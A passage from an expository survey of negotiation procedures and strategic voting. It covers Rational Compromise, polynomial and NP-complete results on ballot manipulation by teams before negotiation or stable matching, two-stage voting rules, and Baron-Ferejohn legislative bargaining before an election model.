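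Adding options is safer when both parties prefer every new option to the previous result, because both will then prefer the new result to the previous one. For example, suppose party 1 opens with the original six options and the parties add an option that each ranks just above o₃. Rational Compromise then returns only the new option.

The difference between the two procedures also shrinks as the list grows. In Anbarci's 2006 paper, the options are spread evenly over all the combinations of benefits that the two parties could receive. When there are very many options, the results of both procedures approach the Equal Area solution. This is the efficient result at which the area of combinations better for one party equals the area of those better for the other.

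### Other procedures that lead to a compromise

Several other two-party procedures have equilibrium results that Rational Compromise would select. Barberà and Coelho (2024), in *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*, describe one that Moulin suggested. One party chooses a number k, and the other decides which of them draws up a shortlist of k options. The party that did not draw up the shortlist then picks an option from it.

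Suppose party 1 chooses k = 3 in the six-option example. Party 2 can draw up the shortlist o₃, o₂, o₁, from which party 1 picks o₃. If party 2 let party 1 draw up the shortlist, party 1 would list o₆, o₅ and o₄, and party 2 would have to accept o₆, so party 2 draws up the list itself. No other k gives party 1 a better result than o₃. When there are two possible compromises, the party that moves second always has the advantage under this procedure, whether the number of options is odd or even.

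Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, extend the idea to policies that can vary continuously, such as a tax rate. Places in a ranking can't be counted in this case, so they measure how good a policy is for a party by the share of all possible policies that the party likes no better than it. A compromise is a policy that maximizes the smaller of the two parties' shares.

In their procedure, party 1 proposes a set of policies. Party 2 can either pick one of them or propose another set that is at least as large, from which party 1 must pick. Suppose the policies run from 0 to 1, party 1 wants a low number, and party 2 wants a high one. If party 1 proposes everything from 0 to s, party 2 can pick s. Party 2's best counterproposal is everything from 1 − s to 1, from which party 1 would pick 1 − s. Party 2 therefore accepts only if s is at least ½, so party 1 proposes everything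 from 0 to ½ and party 2 picks the compromise, ½.

### Why the shortcut is useful

Determining the result directly from two rankings is especially useful when one of them is still undecided. Suppose the members of a team vote on a joint ranking and then use it to negotiate with another party. A strategic member has to know what result each possible team ranking would lead to.

With ten options, the parties could make and refuse offers in 3,628,800 orders, and searching the game tree would mean considering them again for every ranking. With Rational Compromise, the member goes at most six places down each list. If two options first appear on both lists at the same depth, she only needs to know who opens, since the number of options is even. The negotiation therefore adds very little difficulty, and her remaining task is mostly to find out which rankings her vote can bring about.

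## A team that votes on a ranking and then negotiates with it

A party to a negotiation is often a group whose members want different things. The members of an agricultural cooperative that negotiates with the government may disagree about import bans, price controls and tax concessions. The member states of the EU had different priorities when they negotiated with the UK over Brexit. *Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams* (Schmerler and Hazon, 2021) studies teams that deal with such disagreements by voting before they negotiate. A scoring rule combines the members' ballots into one ranking of all the options, and the team then negotiates by alternating offers and vetoes as if this ranking were its own preferences.

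### The result as a function of two rankings

Let T be the team's ranking and R the other party's. T depends on the members' ballots, the scoring rule and a fixed order for breaking ties. After the vote, the team and the other party negotiate as two players, so the equilibrium result depends only on T, R and who makes the first offer. Schmerler and Hazon write N_t(T, R) for the result if the team goes first and N_o(T, R) for the result if the other party does.

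As before, Rational Compromise gives both values. Which party opens matters only when two options reach both top parts at the same depth. In that case, the party that opens gets whichever of the two it prefers if the total number of options is odd, and the other party gets its preferred one if the total is even.

In the basic manipulation problem, one member, the manipulator, knows R and her colleagues' ballots and wants a particular option p to be the result. The question is whether she has a ballot for which N_t(T, R) = N_o(T, R) = p.

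Schmerler and Hazon require success whichever side opens the negotiation, because the members may not know when they vote which side that will be. A ballot that produces p only if the other party opens is risky, and a voter's ranking of the options does not show whether she would want to take that risk.

This requirement also simplifies the problem, because the manipulator then succeeds exactly when, for some depth i, p is the only option that appears in both the team's top i and the other party's top i. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Voting in Negotiating Teams* (2021), defined success this way.

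### An example with five members

Schmerler and Hazon give an example with four options, in which the other party ranks them b, p, a, c. The team uses Borda and breaks ties alphabetically. Four members vote sincerely:

- Member 1: p, c, a, b
- Member 2: p, b, a, c
- Member 3: b, p, a, c
- Member 4: b, a, c, p

These ballots give 8 points each to b and p, 5 to a and 3 to c. The fifth member is the manipulator, and she wants p. Suppose her true ranking is p, b, a, c. The table shows what some of her possible ballots would achieve:

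| Fifth ballot | Points for p, b, a, c | Team ranking | Result if the team opens | Result if the other party opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 5, 3 | b, p, a, c | b | b |
| p, b, a, c (sincere) | 11, 10, 6, 3 | p, b, a, c | b | p |
| p, a, c, b | 11, 8, 7, 4 | p, b, a, c | b | p |
| a, p, c, b | 10, 8, 8, 4 | p, a, b, c | p | p |

The other party's top two options are b and p, so the manipulator has to keep b out of the team's top two. She can't do this if she puts p first, because even with b last on her ballot, b has 8 points, while a can get at most 7 and c at most 5.

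If she puts a first and p second, p still has the most points, and a ties with b. The tie-break favours a, so b drops to third place. That leaves p as the only option in both top twos, so it wins no matter who opens. If the tie-break favoured b over a, no ballot would secure p, because b always has at least 8 points and a has at most 8.

The false ballot works by changing what the delegate would accept. Suppose the team opens by offering c, which the other party refuses. The other party must now offer p, b or a. If it offers a and the delegate refuses, only p and b are left, and the other party can hold out for b. A delegate with the ranking p, b, a, c prefers b to a, so he refuses a, and b wins. A delegate with the ranking p, a, b, c would accept a because he prefers it to b. The other party likes a less than p, so it avoids offering a to him. If it offers b instead, he refuses, and p wins.

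### How this differs from manipulating an ordinary vote

A voter who wants *p* to win an ordinary election under a scoring rule can safely put *p* first, since extra points for *p* never hurt it. In the example, putting *p* first is a mistake because the ballot also has to push *b* down, so the manipulator moves a point from *p* to *a*.

The team's ranking can matter all the way down to the depth at which the two lists first share an alternative. This makes the problem similar to electing a committee, where voters care about which candidates finish in the top i. But a committee's size is normally fixed in advance, whereas here the manipulator's ballot can also affect the depth i at which Rational Compromise stops.

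The participants also change between the stages. In earlier research on voting rules with several stages, the same voters took part throughout. Here, the team members vote first, and then the team negotiates with another party. That party has no vote in the first stage, but its preferences determine which team rankings are worth aiming for.

Finally, the negotiation makes clear what a manipulator wants. When a vote produces only a ranking, it is often unclear whether a false ballot has helped the voter, because her preferences are over options, not rankings. Researchers have therefore had to add assumptions. In 1992, for example, Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken assumed that a voter prefers the group ranking that is closer to her own, measured by how many pairs of options the two rankings order differently.

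That assumption would give the wrong answer in the example. If the fifth member votes sincerely, the team adopts her ranking, but b wins if the team opens. If she casts her false ballot, the team's ranking differs from hers on one pair, but p wins for certain. No assumption about closeness is needed because she cares only about the final result.

### Finding the right ballot

Schmerler and Hazon give a polynomial-time method that works for every scoring rule. It first uses the colleagues' ballots to compute the ranking the team would have without the manipulator. It then tries each depth i at which p could be the only shared option.

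With m options, the two top parts share at least 2i − m options, so p can be the only one they share only if i is at most m/2, rounded up. The manipulator can therefore never secure an option below that position in the other party's ranking, whatever the rest of the team does.

For each depth i at which p is in the other party's top i, the method has four steps:

1. Form a set H of i options. It contains p and the i − 1 options that the colleagues' ranking places highest among those outside the other party's top i.
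2. Put the options in H at the top of the ballot, in the reverse of their order in the colleagues' ranking. The weakest option in H therefore comes first and gets the most help.
3. Put all the other options below them, also in reverse order. The strongest rival therefore comes last.
4. Add this ballot to the others and work out the result. If p wins whoever opens, the manipulator can use the ballot. If not, go on to the next depth.

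If no depth works, no ballot secures p.

In the example, the colleagues' ranking is b, p, a, c. Depth 1 is impossible because the other party's favourite is b. At depth 2, a and c are outside the other party's top two, and a is the higher of these, so H contains p and a. The colleagues rank a below p, so a goes first and p second. Of the other two, b is stronger and goes last, so the ballot is a, p, c, b.

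Under plurality, the method gives the manipulator's single point to the weakest option in H. Suppose the other party again ranks the options b, p, a, c, and the colleagues give five votes to p, three to b and two to a. The manipulator should then vote for a. This ties a with b for second place, a wins the tie-break, and p is secure.

### Why the method never misses a ballot

H is the right target by an exchange argument. Suppose some ballot makes p the only shared option at depth i. The team's top i then consists of p and i − 1 options outside the other party's top i. If one of those i − 1 options, r, is not in H, then some option h in H must be missing from the team's top i. The colleagues rank h above r, because H contains the available options they rank highest.

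If the manipulator swaps h and r on their ballot, h ends up with at least as many points as r had before, and r ends up with at most as many as h had. So h replaces r in the team's top i. Repeating such swaps produces a ballot that makes H the team's top i.

We still have to show that the method orders the ballot in the best way. Every option in H has to finish above every option outside H, so the options in H should get the highest places on the ballot. The option in H with the lowest total is the one most at risk of falling behind an option outside H.

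Suppose a ballot places a stronger option in H above a weaker one, and the manipulator swaps them. The weaker one gains points. The stronger one may lose some, but it still has at least as many as the weaker one had before. The lowest total in H therefore cannot fall, so reverse order is best. Outside H, the option with the highest total could overtake an option in H, and a similar argument shows that reverse order is best there too.

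### Choosing what to aim for

The method tests one option at a time. The manipulator can start with her favourite and work down her ranking until she finds an option she can secure. With 20 options, she has to test at most 100 of the about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots.

If she knows who will open, she can do better, because she no longer needs a ballot that works in both cases. In the example, if she knows the other party will open, she can vote sincerely.

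The method needs only a small change for this. When two options reach both top parts together, the number of options and the opening party determine whose preference decides between them. If the team's preference decides, the manipulator also succeeds when p is the only option in both the team's top i − 1 and the other party's top i. If the other party's preference decides, she also succeeds when p is the only option in both the team's top i and the other party's top i − 1. The method can test these combinations in the same way, with a set H of the appropriate size. Every ballot now leads to a single result, so the first option she can secure, working down from her favourite, is the best she can get.

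A manipulator may instead want to prevent a particular option e from being the result. A ballot achieves this if the result is not e, whether the team or the other party opens the negotiation. Testing whether a ballot can secure each other option separately is not enough, because a successful ballot may lead to different options depending on who opens. Schmerler and Hazon show that this problem also takes only polynomial time for a single manipulator, under any scoring rule.

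### What the manipulator relies on

The manipulator needs to know the total points her colleagues have given each option, but not who gave them. A small mistake about these totals can matter. If member 3 ranked c above a, option a would have 4 points instead of 5 before the fifth vote, and the manipulator could not lift it above b, so no ballot would secure p.

Schmerler and Hazon suggest a case in which a member might know enough to vote strategically. An EU council committee is negotiating with the UK over whether the UK will remain in the agricultural policy and the fishery policy, which gives four options. The UK government's preferences may be public, and Germany, which holds the presidency of the council, may know what the other members want. But governments have reasons to hide their preferences before a negotiation, and so do committee members who expect a colleague to vote strategically.

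The manipulator can use N_t and N_o to predict the result only if the two negotiating parties also know each other's rankings. Hazon and colleagues proved that no pair of strategies for this negotiation is an equilibrium for every possible pair of rankings.

The prediction also assumes that both parties negotiate as the equilibrium requires. A manipulator can tolerate some departures from it, since she cares only about the final option. Hazon and colleagues studied 150 people using this protocol and found that participants tended to reach the equilibrium result even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategies. That is encouraging for the manipulator, but the study tested only the negotiation, without a prior team vote.

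The assumption that the delegate will follow the team's ranking whatever happens is more doubtful. In the example, the false ballot works because the delegate would accept a to avoid b. Yet four of the five members, including the manipulator, prefer b to a. If the delegate could consult the team after an offer of a, they would vote four to one to refuse it. The other party could then safely offer a, and b would win after all. The false ranking helps the manipulator only if the team cannot revise it, just as a threat to wreck a bill is credible only if the voter has given a proxy irrevocable instructions.

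Some teams do keep control during the negotiation. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) compares four arrangements for automated teams. In one, a single representative acts for the team, so the result depends on the representative's negotiating skill and on how similar the members' preferences are. In the other three, the team decides by plurality, by a version of Borda, or by a procedure that guarantees unanimity. A manipulator in a team that keeps voting during the negotiation would have to consider later votes as well as the other party's replies, which the method for a single ballot does not cover.

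### If every member votes strategically

The manipulator also assumes that her colleagues vote sincerely. In the example, member 4 has reason not to, because p is the option he likes least. If he expects the false ballot a, p, c, b, he can swap a and c on his own ballot. Option a then has only 7 points, b returns to second place, and b wins if the team opens.

When every team member is strategic, replacing each possible team ranking with the result of the negotiation that would follow it reduces the analysis to a single vote. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole procedure consists of equilibrium play in every possible negotiation and a set of ballots in which no member can gain by changing only their own.

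There may be several such sets of ballots. Suppose everyone in the example knows that the team will open. The table shows two equilibria with different results:

| Member | True ranking | Ballot in the first equilibrium | Ballot in the second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, c, a, b | p, c, a, b | p, c, a, b |
| 2 | p, b, a, c | p, b, a, c | p, a, c, b |
| 3 | b, p, a, c | b, p, a, c | b, p, a, c |
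| 4 | b, a, c, p | b, c, a, p | b, a, c, p |
| 5 | p, b, a, c | p, b, a, c | a, p, c, b |
| Team ranking | | p, b, a, c | p, a, b, c |
| Result | | b | p |

In the first equilibrium, only member 4 votes insincerely. Members 1, 2 and 5 all prefer p, but none of them alone can push b out of the top two. In the second, members 2 and 5 vote insincerely, and b is so far behind that neither member 3 nor member 4 can get it into the top two.

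Some equilibria are much less plausible. If a team that uses Borda has more members than there are options, any option in the upper half of the other party's ranking can win in equilibrium. The members all cast the same ballot, one that leads to that option, and no single member can change the team's ranking, so this is an equilibrium even if they all dislike the result. As with a single plurality ballot, there is no simple way to rule out all the implausible equilibria when more than two results are possible.

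If the members voted one at a time and knew who would open the negotiation, the procedure would have only one equilibrium result. A computer could find it by backward induction over vote tallies, as in other sequential votes, but using the negotiation's result in place of the voting rule's winner. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of options.

Nobody appears to have published a general solution for the simultaneous vote. Schmerler and Hazon do not analyse it, and their open questions concern other voting rules and faster algorithms for groups of manipulators. Their follow-up with Kraus, *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams* (2022), keeps the vote on a team ranking but replaces the negotiation with a procedure that matches teams to partners. *Negotiable Votes* (2014) lets all the voters be strategic, but it puts the negotiation before the vote, and the voters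 negotiate with each other over how to vote on yes-or-no issues.

Talking before the vote could also change the result in the example. In the first equilibrium, members 2 and 5 both want p, but neither can get it alone. But if both vote a, p, c, b, then a and p finish with 9 points each and b with 6. Option p is then the only one in both top twos, so it wins.

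## Team members who coordinate their votes before a negotiation

Team members who want the same result can achieve more together than alone, often by casting different ballots. Suppose a team uses plurality, ties go to the first option in the alphabet, and the other party ranks the options b, p, a, c. Among eleven sincere colleagues, b and p get four votes each and a gets three. Two manipulators want p to win whichever side opens the negotiation. To keep b out of the team's top two, they need both p and a to finish above it. If both vote for p, a stays behind b, and if both vote for a, p stays behind b. If one votes for p and the other for a, the team's ranking becomes p, a, b, c, which secures p.

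Schmerler and Hazon extended their method for a single manipulator to a group of k manipulators who plan their ballots together. As before, it tries each possible depth i, with a set H of the i options that should fill the top of the team's ranking. This set stays the same for all k ballots, but each new ballot takes account of the previous ones:

1. Write the first ballot as a single manipulator would, with the weakest option in H first and the strongest option outside H last.
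2. Add this ballot to the totals, and write the next one in the same way from the new totals.
3. Continue until there are k ballots, then check whether p wins whoever opens.

In the example, H contains p and a. Option a is the weaker of the two, so the first manipulator votes for it. That leaves p behind both a and b, so the second manipulator votes for p.

### Why x-approval stays easy

Under x-approval rules, including plurality and veto, this method finds successful ballots whenever they exist. Every approval is worth one point, so the manipulators only have to decide how many approvals each option should get.

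If x is smaller than i, the k manipulators give all their approvals to options in H. They can succeed at this depth exactly when no option in H needs more than k of these approvals to finish above the strongest option outside H, and the options in H together need at most kx.

If x is at least i, the manipulators approve all of H on every ballot and choose which other options to leave out. Under veto, each ballot leaves out one option. Suppose b is two points ahead of the weakest option in H, c is one point ahead, and ties favour H. At least three manipulators are then needed, two to veto b and one to veto c.

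The method finds such a division by always helping the lowest-scoring option in H or holding back the highest-scoring option outside H. Schmerler and Hazon prove that the options competing for these positions finish within one point of each other. If the lowest-scoring option in H still falls short, dividing the approvals differently would not help.

### Why Borda becomes hard

Borda gives a different number of points for each place on a ballot, and a manipulator can put only one option in each place. Schmerler and Hazon proved that deciding whether a coalition can secure p under Borda is NP-complete, even with two manipulators.

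Their proof uses a puzzle called Permutation Sum. Given n whole numbers that add up to n(n + 1), the task is to decide whether two rows, each containing the numbers 1 to n once, can have these numbers as their column totals. For 3, 4, 5 the answer is yes, with the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3. For 2, 2, 8, 8 it is no, because a column that adds up to 2 must contain both 1s, so there can be only one such column. Wenci Yu, Han Hoogeveen and Jan Karel Lenstra proved in 2004 that this problem is NP-complete.

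Schmerler and Hazon turn the puzzle into a team vote with 2n + 4 options. For the numbers 3, 4, 5 there are ten options, and two manipulators want a. The rankings are:

- Other party: x₁, x₂, x₃, b, a, c, y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄
- Colleagues: y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄, b, x₁, x₂, x₃, a, c

The other party ranks option a fifth, which is the lowest rank from which anyone can secure an option when there are ten options. The manipulators therefore need a in the team's top five, with b and the three x options below it.

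The colleagues' ballots put b 18 points ahead of a. Two manipulators can give a at most 18 points, so a can draw level with b only if both put a first and b last. a then wins the tie. The colleagues' ballots put x₁, x₂ and x₃ ahead of a by 15, 14 and 13 points, so these options can gain at most 3, 4 and 5 points from the manipulators without overtaking a.

With b last, the lowest places left on each ballot are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The three x options together must therefore receive at least 6 points from each manipulator, or 12 in total. Their limits also add up to 12, so the two ballots have to solve the Permutation Sum problem exactly. A fast method for finding such ballots in every case would also solve every Permutation Sum problem quickly.

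### A fast method that may need one more ballot

The step-by-step method is still fast under Borda, but it can miss a solution. The table shows what it does in the ten-option example, counting points from a's total before the manipulators vote:

| Option | Before | After ballot 1 | After ballot 2 | After ballot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| b | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| x₁ | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
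| x₂ | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| x₃ | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Lowest y option | 19 | 24 | 32 | 37 |

Option c stays well behind a throughout. After two ballots, x₃ is one point ahead of a and takes fifth place, so the method fails. But two manipulators can succeed by giving 1, 3 and 2 points to x₁, x₂ and x₃ on one ballot, and 2, 1 and 3 points on the other. All three options then tie with a at 18 points and lose the tie-break.

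The method fails because it gives the x options equal totals on the first ballot, and the second ballot has to give them unequal points, which makes the totals unequal again. With the successful ballots, the x options have 16, 17 and 15 points after the first ballot, and the second makes their totals equal.

The method succeeds easily with a third manipulator. Schmerler and Hazon proved that whenever k manipulators can secure p, the method finds successful ballots for k + 1 manipulators.

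Their proof compares two groups of options at a depth where k manipulators can succeed. The first group is the options in H that compete for the lowest place in H, which in the example is only a. The second is the outside options that compete to be the strongest rival, which in the example are b and the three x options. Every ballot gives the first group the highest places and the second group the lowest, so no other k ballots could give the first group a higher average or the second a lower one. Since k manipulators can succeed, the first group's average after k ballots must be at least as high as the second's. In the example, both averages are 18 after two ballots.

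Some totals, such as those of x₃ and a, may still be in the wrong order. But if the totals within a group are sorted, neighbouring totals never differ by more than one point. The next ballot gives the most points to the weakest options in each group, so it cannot leave any option's total far from the others.

Let m be the total number of options, u the size of the first group and d the size of the second. After the extra ballot, every option in the first group is at least m − u points above that group's old average, and every option in the second group is at most d − 1 points above the second group's old average. The groups have at most m members together, so m − u is greater than d − 1, and the first group finishes ahead. In the example, these bounds give a at least 27 points and its rivals at most 21.

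If the colleagues' ballots stay fixed and the method first succeeds with K manipulators, the smallest coalition that can succeed has K or K − 1 members. So the method can miss a successful manipulation only when the coalition needs every one of its members. This guarantee holds only if the extra manipulator adds a ballot. Persuading a sincere colleague to join replaces his sincere ballot, which may have been helping the coalition.

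### Preventing a result

Sometimes the manipulators agree only on an option e that they want to avoid. If e is in the lower half of the other party's ranking, it cannot be the result. Otherwise, they can use the same method with a different set H, chosen for each depth i from the options other than e. H contains the colleagues' favourite among the other party's top i and the i − 1 other options that the colleagues rank highest. If these become the team's top i, the two sides share an acceptable option by depth i, and e is not among the options they share.

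Schmerler and Hazon show that the earlier results carry over. The problem is easy under x-approval and NP-complete under Borda, where one extra manipulator is again enough for the fast method.

The Borda result was surprising because it is easy to stop an option e from winning an ordinary Borda election. The manipulators can try each rival in turn, putting it first and e last on all their ballots, and check whether it overtakes e.

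Before a negotiation, it may be impossible for another option to overtake e, so the manipulators may need another way to avoid it. In Schmerler and Hazon's construction, the colleagues rank e so far ahead that it always comes first in the team's ranking. The other party ranks b₁ first, b₂ second and e third. To avoid e, the manipulators must get b₁ or b₂ into the team's top two, and only b₁ has enough points to get there. It has to finish above every option except e, so the manipulators must limit all these rivals' points at once, which again amounts to solving Permutation Sum.

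### Easy stages can make a hard procedure

Adding a negotiation therefore makes it harder to prevent a result under Borda, but preventing one under x-approval remains easy. Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *Manipulating Two Stage Voting Rules*, found that the difficulty of manipulating each stage does not, in general, determine the difficulty of manipulating the whole procedure. In the procedures they studied, voters submit one ranking each, a first rule eliminates some candidates, and a second rule uses the same rankings to choose among the rest. The first stage, the second stage and the whole procedure can each be easy or hard to manipulate, and all eight combinations occur.

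The table gives three of their examples for coalitions whose members' votes may have different weights. The hard rules in it are based on the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places:

| First stage | Second stage | Whole | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Hard | Keep the two candidates with the most first places, then take a majority vote |
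| Easy | Hard | Easy | Plurality leaves only one candidate, so the second rule has no effect |
| Hard | Hard | Easy | For any votes, the two rules together amount to a majority vote between two fixed candidates |

The last example is artificial, but even a simple addition to a familiar rule can make that rule harder to manipulate. Suppose a group elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses plurality. Sincere voters with a total weight of 6 rank the candidates a, b, p, and others with the same total weight rank them b, a, p. The manipulators also have a total weight of 6, and ties favour their candidate, p.

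Under plurality alone, they would all put p first and win the three-way tie. But now they also have to keep a and b level in a head-to-head vote, because otherwise a or b is the Condorcet winner. To do this, they must split their weight equally between a and b for second place, which is possible with weights of 3, 2 and 1 but not with 4, 1 and 1. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete.

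Letting people vote again in the second stage can make manipulation easier or harder. Narodytska and Walsh give an example of a plurality election with a runoff between the top two. In its smallest version, two voters rank the candidates a, b, p, two rank them b, a, p, one ranks them b, p, a, and two rank them p, a, b. If all three candidates tie, b is eliminated.

Two manipulators want p, who would lose a runoff against b. They can eliminate b only if one of them votes for a and the other for p. If these ballots also count in the runoff, a beats p five votes to four. If the manipulators can vote again, both support p, who wins by the same margin. Narodytska and Walsh suggest using subgame-perfect equilibrium to predict such repeated votes, but they leave open how hard it is to compute.

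### Teams that vote before a matching

In the follow-up by Schmerler and colleagues, teams that vote by Borda enter a matching procedure, which might pair teams of students with professors who supervise projects. There are as many teams as professors, and each needs one partner. In each round of the procedure, due to David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, everyone on the proposing side without a partner proposes to their favourite among those who have not yet rejected them. Everyone on the other side provisionally keeps their best proposal and rejects the rest. The final matching is stable, meaning that no team and professor would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

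When the teams propose, a team cannot get a partner it ranks higher by misreporting its ranking. A member may still gain from a false ballot, because her ranking may differ from the team's. To gain, she must foresee which professors would keep the team if it proposed to them before her preferred professor.

To find these professors, she starts with her colleagues' ranking and works out the match. If the team gets a professor it ranks above her target, she moves that professor to just below the target and works out the match again. If the team gets a professor it ranks below the target, no team ranking can secure the target. Otherwise, she has a list of professors whom the team must rank below the target. She puts the target first on her ballot and the listed professors last, with the strongest lowest. Putting the target first is always safe here, unlike before a negotiation.

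When the professors propose, a manipulator must foresee how a rejection would change later proposals. Suppose the preferences are:

- Professors 1 and 3: team T, team S, team R
- Professor 2: team S, team T, team R
- Team S: professor 1, professor 2, professor 3

If team T ranks professor 2 first, professor 1 second and professor 3 third, it keeps professor 1's proposal and rejects professor 3. Team S keeps professor 2, and T ends up with professor 1. If T instead ranks professor 3 above professor 1, it rejects professor 1, who then proposes to S. Team S drops professor 2, who proposes to T, so T gets its favourite.

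The manipulator therefore has to plan for two professors, her target and the second-best one who will propose to the team. If she places both correctly, the order of the professors below them does not affect the match. Schmerler and colleagues test each possible second-best professor, placing him as high as possible in the team's ranking but below the target.

The table compares the results for teams that use Borda. Its last column shows how many extra manipulators guarantee that the fast method succeeds whenever the original coalition could:

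| Second stage | One manipulator | Coalition | Extra manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Easy | NP-complete | 1 |
| Matching, team proposes | Easy | NP-complete | 1 |
| Matching, team receives proposals | Easy | NP-complete | 2 |

Schmerler and colleagues leave open what happens when the manipulators belong to different teams.

### What the hardness protects against

With four options under Borda, two manipulators have only 300 pairs of ballots to consider. With ten options, there are about 6.6 trillion pairs, which a computer testing a billion per second could check in under two hours. With fifteen, the same search would take about 27 million years. Even then, computational hardness protects a team only against a coalition that needs all its members and for which the fast method fails. The proofs do not show how often real teams face such coalitions.

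Computational hardness can also be a weak protection against coordinated voting when votes have different weights. Dividing a list of numbers into groups with equal sums is hard in general, but a computer can do it quickly if the numbers are whole and of moderate size, such as numbers of shares.

The need to cooperate may be a greater obstacle. The manipulators have to agree on a target, learn how their colleagues will vote, and trust one another to cast the planned ballots. If they vote in turn without knowing what later manipulators will do, they cannot decide all the ballots in advance.

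A misunderstanding can leave the manipulators worse off than if they had voted sincerely. In the plurality example, if both vote sincerely for p, p wins when the other party opens the negotiation. If each instead thinks it is her job to vote for a, both do, and b wins no matter who opens.

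## Parliaments that bargain after an election

Under proportional representation, one party rarely wins a majority of seats, so parties usually have to negotiate over who governs and with what policy. Voters who care about policy need to predict how these negotiations would go after different election results, so backward induction starts with the bargaining in parliament. Unlike a team's ranking, which contains instructions for a negotiator, the voters' ballots determine how strong each negotiator is.

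### Dividing a budget by majority vote

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature in which an odd number of members, n, divide a budget among their districts. In each session, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if a majority accepts it. If the proposal fails, another random draw determines who proposes in the next session. Members value a benefit that arrives one session later at δ times its present value, where δ is at most 1. This discount factor can represent impatience or the risk of losing one's seat.

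Suppose there are three members, each equally likely to be picked to propose, and only two sessions. In the second session, the proposer keeps the whole budget, because a rejection would leave everyone with nothing and members accept when they are indifferent. Each member therefore has one chance in three of getting everything in that session, so rejecting the first proposal is worth δ/3 to her. The first proposer needs one vote besides her own, so she offers δ/3 to one colleague and nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − δ/3. If δ is 0.9, she gets 70% of the budget and that colleague gets 30%.

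Backward induction cannot be used when there is no last session. But if the members behave the same way in every session and the first proposal always passes, they divide the whole budget immediately. Each of the three members therefore expects a third of it before the proposer is chosen at random. Rejecting an offer is again worth δ/3, so the proposer makes the same offer as before. With n members, the proposer offers δ/n to each of (n − 1)/2 others and keeps more than half of the budget.

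A good chance of proposing later can be a disadvantage. Suppose there are two sessions, δ is 1, and in each session member 1 proposes with probability 40% and the other two with probability 30% each. If the first proposal fails, member 1 expects 40% of the budget and the others expect 30% each. If either of the others proposes first, they offer 30% to the third member and nothing to member 1, because her vote would require 40%. Member 1 gets 70% if she proposes first and nothing otherwise, so she expects 28% overall, while each of the others expects 36%.

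These results depend on a rule against amendments. If another member, also picked at random, can offer a rival proposal before the final vote, the first proposer may give benefits to more members than she needs for a win, to reduce the risk of an amendment. The benefits are then spread more evenly, and agreement can take several sessions.

### Patient members can support almost any division

Without a last session, the game has many other subgame-perfect equilibria. Baron and Ferejohn proved that any division of the budget can be an equilibrium result if there are at least five members and δ is below 1 but above

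(n + 2) / (2(n − 1)).

This bound is 0.875 for five members and about 0.52 for 101.

For example, five members with a δ of 0.9 could give the whole budget to member 1. In this equilibrium, every proposer offers that division and everyone votes for it. Members gain nothing by voting against it, because the next proposer would offer it again.

Suppose member 2 instead proposes 40% for himself and 30% each for members 3 and 4. As punishment, the members' strategies require the next proposer, whoever it is, to offer 50% to member 3, 25% each to members 1 and 5, and nothing to member 2. Waiting for this is worth 45% to member 3, who would get only 30% by accepting now. Members 1 and 5 would get nothing now, so they also prefer to wait. These three form a majority and reject member 2's proposal, so he gains nothing by making it. A proposer who does not carry out the punishment is punished in the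 same way.

Unlike the threat to wreck a bill, these threats survive subgame perfection, because nobody can gain by departing from them when the time comes.

Baron and Ferejohn's theorem does not apply to three members, because it would require a discount factor above 1.25 and discount factors cannot exceed 1. But Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski proved in *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2018) that any division giving each of the three members a positive share is an equilibrium outcome for some discount factor. Agreement can also take arbitrarily long.

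### The case for and against stationary strategies

To get a definite prediction, most researchers consider only stationary equilibria, in which earlier proposals and votes do not affect how members act. Cho and Duggan (2003) report in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* that Hülya Eraslan showed in 2002 that this restriction leaves only one prediction for how a budget is divided, the one Baron and Ferejohn had found.

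Baron and Ferejohn's main argument for stationarity was that punishments require too much knowledge. Members would have to know everything that had happened so far, which is unrealistic if δ reflects the chance of re-election and newcomers replace those who lose. Some members would also have to help punish others when they gain nothing by it. Cho and Duggan add that people may settle on stationary strategies because such strategies are simple. Stationarity also simplifies each vote to a choice between the proposal and a single known prospect.

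However, subgame-perfect equilibrium allows players' strategies to depend on the past. Cho and Duggan point out that long-standing institutions may develop norms that depend on past play, and a parliament with stable parties is such an institution. Players may not need a long memory to punish deviations. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski showed in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games* that when agreement has to be unanimous, patient players can support any agreement with strategies that depend only on the current and previous periods. In laboratory experiments, groups often depart from the stationary prediction.

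How much the stationarity assumption matters depends on what members are negotiating about. Cho and Duggan studied bargaining over a policy on a line, with single-peaked preferences. They allowed non-stationary strategies but ruled out randomisation. In their model, as members become very patient, every policy that can pass in equilibrium approaches the median member's favourite.

When members are dividing a budget, they can always redivide it to reward a new majority for rejecting a proposal. When they are choosing a policy on a line, the median member's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so they have no comparable way to reward a majority for rejecting it. The problem of too many equilibria is therefore most serious when parties are dividing money or ministries.

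### Adding an election

In *Elections, Coalitions, and Legislative Outcomes*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1988) put an election before the bargaining. They avoided the problem of too many bargaining equilibria by allowing only three attempts to form a government. Three parties compete under proportional representation, in this order:

1. The parties choose platforms on a left–right line.
2. Each voter votes for one party.
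3. Every party above a minimum share of the vote gets seats in proportion to its votes. A party with a majority of seats carries out its platform.
4. If there is no majority, the largest party proposes a policy and a division of the benefits of office, such as ministries. If the proposal fails, the second-largest party makes one, and then the smallest. If all three fail, a caretaker government takes over and every party's payoff is zero.

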